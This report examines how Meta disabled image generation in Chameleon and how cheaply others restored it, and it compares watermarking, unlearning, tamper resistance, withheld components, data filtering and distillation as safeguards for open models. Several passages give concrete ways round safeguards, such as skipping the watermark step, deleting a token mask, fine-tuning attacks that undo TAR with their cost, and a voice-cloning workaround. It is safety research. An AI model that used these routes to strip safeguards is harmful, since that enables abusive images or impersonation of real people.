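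*UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) found higher rates of unsafe pictures. Judged by three AI models, open models broke safety rules on 43 to 73 percent of text-to-image prompts, compared with 26 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5. Janus-Pro's rate was 64 percent, nearly twice as high as in Peng and colleagues' test, so these numbers depend heavily on the prompts and the judges. They also depend on how well a model follows prompts, because a model that can't follow a harmful prompt fails to draw the harmful part. Anole often left out guitars and pedestrians, and it might leave out a weapon for the same reason.

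A direct test of Anole would be fairly easy. It could follow *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), which switched off all external filters, generated ten pictures per prompt with each of seven other models and used a classifier to label the unsafe ones. Given Anole's lack of safety tuning for images and the results for similar models, it would probably produce a good share of the harmful pictures users requested, though often crudely.

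There is no well-known case of someone misusing Anole or Lumina-mGPT, but this is weak evidence that nobody did. People who make illegal or abusive pictures rarely say which model they used, and investigators usually can't tell from the picture. Many such images never become public. GAIR's request for reports relies on well-meaning users, who are the least likely to generate harmful material. The lack of known cases does count somewhat against large-scale misuse, which would have been harder to miss.

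### The detection research Meta had hoped for

Meta had invited outside researchers to use Chameleon for work on detection and mitigation. Jovanović and colleagues did this kind of work a year later, but they did it largely inside Meta and used the weights Meta had not released.

Their method hides a statistical signal in the choice of image tokens. A secret key divides the 8,192 image tokens into a "green" quarter and a "red" remainder, and the software adds 2 to the logit of every green token before it picks one. If the green tokens together had a 25 percent chance at some step, they now have about 71 percent. To check a picture, the detector converts it back into tokens and counts the green ones. The probability of finding at least *S* green tokens by luck is

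$$p = \Pr(X \ge S), \qquad X \sim \mathrm{Binomial}(T, \gamma)$$

where *T* is the number of tokens counted and γ is the green share, here 0.25. In an unmarked picture with 1,024 tokens, about 256 would be green, and 290 or more would occur less than once in a hundred pictures. The actual detector counts repeated tokens only once, so *T* is smaller in practice.

The difficulty is that a picture doesn't convert back into exactly the tokens that produced it. In one of the older models Jovanović and colleagues tested, a third of the tokens changed even when the picture was unedited. To reduce these changes, they retrained the image decoder and a copy of the encoder together, which took 20 GPU-hours for Chameleon and left the transformer unchanged.

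At a false alarm rate of 1 percent, the detector recognised 98 percent of Chameleon's unedited pictures even before this retraining. The retraining raised the detection rate for blurred, brightened or compressed pictures from 50 to 89 percent. It didn't help with flipped, rotated or cropped pictures, of which the detector caught only 2 percent. Adding a second hidden signal, which shows how someone has moved the picture, raised this to 64 percent but lowered the rate for blurring and similar edits to 76 percent.

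This would not have made an open release of Chameleon much safer. The method assumes that a company runs the model on its own servers. The software, not the weights, gives the green tokens their bonus, so anyone with a copy of the model could leave out that step. Jovanović and colleagues also used one fixed division into green and red for Chameleon's images, assuming that outsiders can't access the image tokenizer. But Meta had released Chameleon's tokenizer in 2024. An attacker with enough marked pictures could convert them into tokens and look for tokens that appear unusually often.

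*Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models* (2026), whose code is on Meta's research account, comes closer to what an open release would need. It describes training the watermark into the generator or the image decoder, so that removing it requires changing the weights. Anole shows that such changes can take little compute, and a user could also swap the marked decoder for Chameleon's original one. Still, the watermark would remain in images made by anyone who used the model unmodified.

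Researchers outside Meta worked on the same problem. *ClusterMark* (Lukovnikov and Müller, 2025) gives similar image tokens the same colour, so that a small change in the picture is less likely to turn a green token red. *CHORD* (2026) builds on this work and discusses attackers who try to work out which tokens are green. The text-only Chameleon contributed little to this detection research, which Meta had wanted. Anole was more useful because it let outsiders try Jovanović and colleagues' method on a model of the same design.

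### Whether withholding was worthwhile

Meta's restriction delayed public access to the image output of Chameleon 7B by 20 days, much less than the half-year Meta held the finished models before releasing them. The delay was much longer for people who rely on standard software, because the official Transformers library still didn't support Chameleon's image output almost two years later.

The restriction probably also put off casual users. In the article on ICLR Blogposts, GAIR writes that it "dampened the enthusiasm of many researchers". GAIR had an interest in stressing this, since it made Anole look more valuable, but the claim is plausible. It is less clear that deterring them made anyone safer, because someone who wanted harmful pictures could use SDXL, which had been public for about a year, made better images and didn't need repairing. The restriction probably most affected researchers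 interested in Chameleon's unusual design.

Meta itself had more to gain, because it could truthfully say that it had not released an image generator and that anyone who made a harmful picture with Chameleon was using a version somebody else had altered against Meta's terms. Critics could reply that Meta left nearly all of the image-generation ability in the download and should have expected someone to restore it. The defence would still be partly persuasive, because people tend to blame whoever acted last. But shifting responsibility doesn't reduce the risk to the public. Responsibility passed to a university laboratory that had done no safety work on the images, and then to leloy, who didn't keep the licence.

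Meta also gave up the chance to release image output with its own safeguards. It had tuned the model's text output strictly, so it could probably also have trained the model to refuse many harmful image requests. Instead, the public got Anole, whose developers had not done this training. Users could have removed Meta's safeguards by fine-tuning or bypassed them by forcing the model to start an image. But the safeguards would still have worked on casual users who ran the model as delivered, the same people the restriction was supposed to deter. However, Meta might have made the image version as quick to refuse as the text version, which would have given researchers a good reason to remove the safeguards.

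Anole restored image output for about $8 of computing, so the restriction couldn't stop a capable group. A weak barrier can still be worth having if it causes few problems. Meta's did cause some, mainly for researchers, who had to study an approximation of Chameleon.

Chameleon gave malicious users few new options, since even Meta's own version scored well below SDXL on GenEval. Its one distinctive ability was to mix text and pictures in a single answer, which might help someone produce fake illustrated articles. But Anole was poor at this, and a person could get better results by using a text model and an image generator separately. Withholding image output therefore prevented little harm, and seems to have protected Meta's reputation more than the public. Restoring it probably did little harm.

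### Meta's later open models

Meta doesn't seem to have released the image-producing version of Chameleon since. Its later open models Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 accept images and answer in text. Neither is known to have a hidden ability to generate images, although both come with the ban on enabling disabled functions.

Muse Glimmer also answers only in text, though it accepts images and video. According to Hugging Face, it consists of a 2-billion-parameter encoder that turns pictures into vectors and a 28-billion-parameter text decoder. The published design has no codebook of image patches and no network to turn the model's output into pixels. A user who wanted pictures would have to add these parts and probably train the model to generate images, since nothing in the description suggests that Meta did so. The Apache 2.0 licence doesn't prohibit this. Many models that take images as input but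 don't generate them use a separate encoder in the same way, and there is no sign that Meta chose the design because of Anole.

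## How other ways of leaving out a capability have held up

Meta blocked image generation in Chameleon by damaging a small part of the weights, and the block took little effort to undo. A developer can also withhold a capability from an open model by blocking it in software, leaving out a component it depends on, or training the model without the necessary data. A software block leaves the whole ability in the download, damaged weights leave most of it, a missing component takes some of it away, and training without the data leaves nothing to restore. Restoration generally takes more work when more of the ability is missing, because the user has to supply the missing part.

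### A switch in the software

A developer can disable a capability in the program that runs the model, without changing the weights. The program may refuse certain requests, mask certain tokens or check each output before showing it. This can work well where users can't alter the program, but people who download the weights can run them with a different one. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), which presents software for testing open models with and without their safeguards, points out that developers can't constrain the inputs and outputs of a model that users access directly.

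A capability that is switched off in code can be restored by editing the code, without any training. For example, removing Hugging Face's mask on Chameleon's image tokens required deleting two lines. A switch can still stop people who never edit the software they install.

### Changing the weights

A user needs training examples and computing time to undo a change to the weights. GAIR needed little of either for Chameleon, but Meta had apparently damaged only part of the output head. A developer can instead train the whole network to suppress a capability, which researchers call unlearning.

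Ordinary unlearning doesn't last either. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) tested several methods on Meta's text model Llama 3 8B using WMDP, a multiple-choice test that serves as a proxy for knowledge about biological, chemical and cyber weapons without asking for anything dangerous. The original model got 70.5 percent of the biology questions right, where guessing gives 25 percent. RMU, a method that pushes the model's internal vectors for such material in a random direction, lowered this to 31.2 percent. After fine-tuning, the score averaged 64.9 percent.

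The team then tried to train resistance into the model, with a method called TAR. At each of 750 steps, the training program simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model for 64 steps. It measures how much the attack achieved and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. In simplified form, TAR looks for weights θ that minimise

$$\lambda_1\,\mathbb{E}_{a}\big[L_{\text{resist}}(a(\theta))\big] + \lambda_2\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

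where *a*(θ) is the model after attack *a*, the average runs over many simulated attacks, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two goals. The first penalty is low when the attacked model is still very unsure how to continue a text on the forbidden subject. The second keeps the model's behaviour on other subjects close to what it was.

Across 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long, the model protected with TAR averaged 35.2 percent on the biology questions. TAR also lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by about 11 points, averaged over the three weapons subjects. It did much less to preserve refusals. After fine-tuning, 63.9 percent of attempts to get harmful answers succeeded, compared with 72.5 percent for a model with ordinary refusal training.

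An average over 26 attacks overstates a defence's strength, since an attacker can try several and keep the best result. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, reran three of the original attacks five times each, changing only the random seed. TAR's developers had reported that two of the three failed completely. In the reruns, the best attempt with each attack scored above 60 percent, close to the unprotected model's score.

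They also found that some attacks had failed because the first few training steps produced enormous corrections, which wrecked the model before it could relearn anything. Starting with smaller steps avoided this, and the attack then worked reliably. Tamirisa and colleagues had met a similar problem with an earlier penalty, which hindered the simulated attacker only at the start. Even fine-tuning on the harmless biology texts that TAR was supposed to leave alone largely restored the removed knowledge, much as four photographs of faces had been enough for Chameleon to draw camels again.

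These attacks ran for 1,000 steps with up to 64 examples per step. If each example has 2,048 tokens, one run would take about 14 GPU-hours on A100 processors, by the rule of thumb used for Chameleon's training. Five runs would cost about $140 at $2 per GPU-hour, which is many times Anole's $8 but still within a student's budget.

TAR also did more harm to the model than its developers' tests had shown. Qi and colleagues found that the model's score on school mathematics problems fell from 74.4 to 4.8 percent. It often gave nonsensical replies to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?", and it complied with harmful requests on other subjects more often than before. An earlier version answered harmless biology questions more fluently, but its score on the weapons questions rose from 25 to over 45 percent when the researchers put the questions in Llama 3's normal chat format, without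 any further training.

Qi and colleagues describe the TAR paper's original claim as resistance to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. A later version of the paper, which cites their work, claims resistance to hundreds of steps. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that a model that withstands fine-tuning may still not be secure, because users can manipulate its prompts or internal vectors with far fewer resources.

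### Leaving out a component

When a developer leaves a component out of the download, users have to build or find a replacement. For example, two recent open speech models are designed to read text aloud in the voice of a short recording, but their developers withheld the part that turns the recording into numbers the model can use. They released the main network, which speaks in whatever voice those numbers describe.

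The Paris laboratory Kyutai (2025) released a text-to-speech model with 1.6 billion parameters in July 2025. The full system imitates the voice, intonation, mannerisms and recording quality of a 10-second sample. Kyutai did not release the network that analyses the sample, so that people could clone voices only with consent. It offered hundreds of ready-made voices instead and invited people to donate their own. Its online voice library includes instructions for adding a voice, under a heading that marks them as intended for Kyutai's own developers.

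It is unclear whether anyone has rebuilt the missing network, and there may now be less reason to. According to Kyutai's *Text-to-speech* page, in January 2026 the laboratory released Pocket TTS, a smaller model that users can run on their own computers to clone a voice from any audio sample. This gave the public much of what Kyutai had withheld six months earlier, though it didn't restore the larger model.

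The French company Mistral released Voxtral TTS in March 2026. *Voxtral TTS* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that native speakers comparing cloned voices preferred Voxtral to a commercial rival, ElevenLabs Flash v2.5, 68.4 percent of the time. But the public version can't clone voices because it lacks the encoder weights, and the software stops with an error if a user supplies a recording (vLLM's guide, *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603*). Mistral's download page, also titled *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603*, offers 20 preset voices and directs users who want others to the company's AI Studio. Mistral may therefore have had a commercial reason for withholding the encoder as well as a concern about misuse.

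According to Mistral's *Voxtral TTS* announcement, the network that converts audio to codes and back has 300 million parameters in two symmetrical halves. The missing half, the encoder, should therefore have about 150 million, which is under 4 percent of the whole system but more than four times as many as in Chameleon's damaged rows. A user who wants a replacement has to train one from scratch, but can work from the public decoder, which still determines what each code sounds like.

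Towards Data Science's *A Guide to Voice Cloning on Voxtral with a Missing Encoder* describes a workaround that uses the public parts to find suitable codes for one recording. Processing eight seconds of audio took about an hour on an Apple computer and made approximate voice cloning possible. With Anole, GAIR repaired Chameleon once for all later pictures, whereas this method must be repeated for each new recording. But an hour is not long for somebody who wants to imitate one particular person, which is probably the misuse that matters most.

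It is unclear whether anyone has trained a full replacement for Voxtral's encoder. Many people could have tried, since Hugging Face counted 86,736 downloads in one month in mid-2026. Mistral has since listed the model as deprecated and recommends a successor, but this doesn't affect the copies people already have.

The protection gained by leaving out a component depends on what it contained. The speech encoders only translated a recording into the model's own format, so the ability to speak in an unfamiliar voice stayed in the public weights. The diffusion model in a system like Emu2 contributes much more, so leaving it out would withhold more of the capability.

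### Knowledge the model never learned

The most thorough way to leave out a capability is to keep the relevant material out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They trained some on ordinary text and others on text from which they had removed documents related to biological weapons.

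The filter first searched every document for terms from a list, such as "pathogen". If it found at least two, it either removed the document or passed it to a small language model, which judged whether the content was really a problem. The strictest version skipped that check and removed 8 to 9 percent of all documents. Filtering took a day and a half on 80 H100 processors. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests, but they did no better than chance on a version of the WMDP biology questions that doesn't show the possible answers together.

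The team tested how long the filtering would hold by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the missing subjects. The filtered models still resisted relearning the material after 10,000 steps, more than ten times as many as the best earlier safeguards had withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text, which quickly undid one of those safeguards, had no effect on the filtered models.

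Each attack took about 17 hours on two H200 processors, or 34 GPU-hours. That is more than eight times as many as Anole used, and on faster hardware. It is a lower limit on the compute needed to recover the knowledge, since the team stopped before the models had done so. The attack still used only 0.06 percent as many tokens as the original training. That share is about 100 times Anole's share of Chameleon's training compute, but a tenth of Lumina-mGPT's. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether filtering would hold against a university group with a modest grant.

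Data may be a bigger obstacle than computing. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that the 10,000 steps cost about $200. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP questions and documents cost over $200,000 to make, and they expect that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars on good training text. The essay's author knows of no rigorous study of how tamper resistance changes with model size, so these figures may not carry over to larger models.

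Filtered models could still use a passage containing the answer when the team put it in the prompt, a weakness that fine-tuning tests don't reveal. A method called circuit breaking, which scrambles the model's internal processing of a subject, prevented this, but none of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with passages in the prompt. The team also tried to strengthen the filter by adding false documents about biology, but this often made the models better at answering the questions. The models may have learned enough of the subject's vocabulary to guess well.

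Other researchers have had less success filtering out toxic text. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which a model can learn only from a small set of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests, which a model can pick up almost anywhere.

### Copying a model without the capability

Filtering requires a developer to decide what to withhold before training. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, looked for a way to get a similar result afterwards. They used distillation, in which one model, the student, learns to reproduce the probabilities that another, the teacher, gives to each possible next token. The penalty is

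$$D = \sum_{t}\sum_{i} p_{t,i}\,\log\frac{p_{t,i}}{q_{t,i}}$$

where *p* is the teacher's probability for token *i* at position *t* and *q* is the student's. It is zero when the two agree everywhere.

One of their experiments shows the difference between a suppressed capability and an absent one. They trained a small model, with 100 million parameters, on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then distilled the English-only model into two students: the bilingual model and a new network with random weights. Both came to behave almost exactly like the teacher, so neither would have appeared to know Korean in an ordinary test. But when the researchers trained them on Korean for up to 500 steps, the formerly bilingual model relearned it quickly, while the new network was about as slow as the English-only model.

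A developer wouldn't normally have an English-only teacher. Lee and colleagues therefore took the bilingual model, suppressed its Korean with ordinary unlearning and distilled the result into a new network. This also made relearning Korean much slower, in some cases nearly as slow as after perfect filtering. The suppressed Korean was still in the teacher's weights, but the new network was trained only on the teacher's outputs.

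Starting from random weights is expensive, so the team also tried starting from a partly ruined copy:

$$\theta_{\text{start}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here *N* is random noise, β sets its strength and α sets how much of the old network to discard. A higher α makes the removed capability harder to restore, but repairing the wanted abilities takes longer. Meta apparently used noise on Chameleon too, but only on rows that text output doesn't need. Lee and colleagues applied it to the whole network and then restored only the wanted abilities.

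At its strongest, this method matched the resistance of a filtered model using 60 to 80 percent of the training steps. However, the teacher also has to process the text at every step. If the teacher and the model being trained are the same size, this adds about a third to the computation, bringing the total to between 80 and 107 percent of that needed to train a filtered model from scratch. The method mainly reduces the work of sorting data, since it needs labels for only about 0.01 percent of it.

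The results were less clear on a more realistic model, Gemma 2 2B. The team reduced the old weights' strength by only a quarter and repaired the model with text equal to only 0.015 percent of its original training data. The model resisted relearning better than after unlearning alone, but its general knowledge score was 4.88 percent lower. Other methods offered a similar trade-off.

The table puts the four depths side by side, with the best available figure for each.

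| What the developer does | What a user must supply | Evidence on cost |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks the capability in software | An edit to the code | No training |
| Damages or retrains the weights | Examples and a short training run | 4 GPU-hours for Anole, an estimated 14 per attempt against TAR |
| Leaves out a component | A replacement or a workaround | About an hour on an Apple computer for each short recording, with approximate results |
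| Never teaches the capability | The missing knowledge, as training data | More than 34 GPU-hours |

### What Meta could have done with Chameleon

Nobody seems to have tried any of the deeper methods on Chameleon, so how they would have worked can only be inferred from its design and from experiments on other models.

The easiest extra step would have been to leave out the image decoder, which would not have affected image understanding. Jovanović and colleagues adapted the existing decoder in 20 GPU-hours, and training a replacement from scratch would take longer. Leaving out the decoder might have increased the time needed to restore image generation from half an hour to days or weeks, but the transformer body would have kept the ability to compose pictures.

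Removing Chameleon's ability to generate images means changing the network below its output head. When Chameleon answers a question about a photograph, each layer uses the layer below's output for the image patches. Only the head uses the last layer's output for a patch, to predict the next patch. Meta could therefore have trained the last layer to produce useless vectors at image positions and normal ones at text positions, with little effect on the model's ability to read images. But a user could then attach a new head one layer further down, as Kou and colleagues attached one at the top for Orthus. To prevent this, Meta would have had to change lower and lower layers, and eventually it would have reached vectors that the model needs to recognise what is in a photograph.

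It's hard to say how much image understanding Chameleon would have lost with this approach. Suppressing one branch of biology with TAR lowered the model's general knowledge score by about 11 points and ruined its mathematics, even though biology has little to do with arithmetic. Understanding and generating images have a lot in common, so TAR would probably have done more damage to Chameleon's image understanding. The suppression might not have lasted either, because anyone trying to restore image generation can get millions of captioned images for free and try different settings until one works.

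A text-only distilled copy looks more promising. Meta would have trained a new network of the same design on the usual mixture of pictures and text, but applied the distillation penalty only at text positions. The student would have had to learn to read images, because the teacher's answers depend on them. Without corrections for predicting patches, the training would not have taught it to generate pictures. Meta wouldn't have needed to suppress image output in the teacher first.

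Such a copy might have read images nearly as well as the original. It would not have been trained to predict the 1,024 patches in each picture, which may have taught Chameleon a lot about what things look like. But the teacher had that training, and a student would learn more from the teacher's probabilities than from the bare text of a correct answer. The loss of nearly 5 percent on Gemma came after very little repair training, so it is a poor guide to how much would be lost after thorough repair.

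The copy would also have been much harder to turn into an image generator. Lumina-mGPT took about 5,400 GPU-hours with a body that could already compose pictures, so reaching the same quality from a model that could only read them would probably have taken more. A well-funded group could still have done it, because training material for image generation is widely available, unlike material for the biology in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment.

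Cost would have been the obstacle for Meta. A full distillation costs about as much as training the model again, roughly $1.7 million in computing for the 7B version and $10 million for both sizes. A light version like the one for Gemma, with 0.015 percent of the original data, would have taken fewer than 200 GPU-hours for the 7B model but left much more of the old network in place. Nobody knows how much distillation between these two extremes would have made image generation hard to recover.

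Meta technically could have made a text-only copy, because it had the data, the processors and the original model. But it was probably not worth spending millions of dollars to withhold an image generator that was weaker than free alternatives. The calculation would be different for a more dangerous capability, or for a developer that already plans to distil a large model into a smaller one to make it cheaper to run. Lee and colleagues point out that removing a capability adds little to the cost for such a developer.

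Before the release, Meta could also have tested its block by trying to undo it. A repair like GAIR's would have taken someone a few days and shown how easy image output was to restore. There is no public sign that Meta tried this. In 2025, *The Safety Gap Toolkit* found little evidence that leading developers of open models thoroughly test what their models can do with the safeguards removed.
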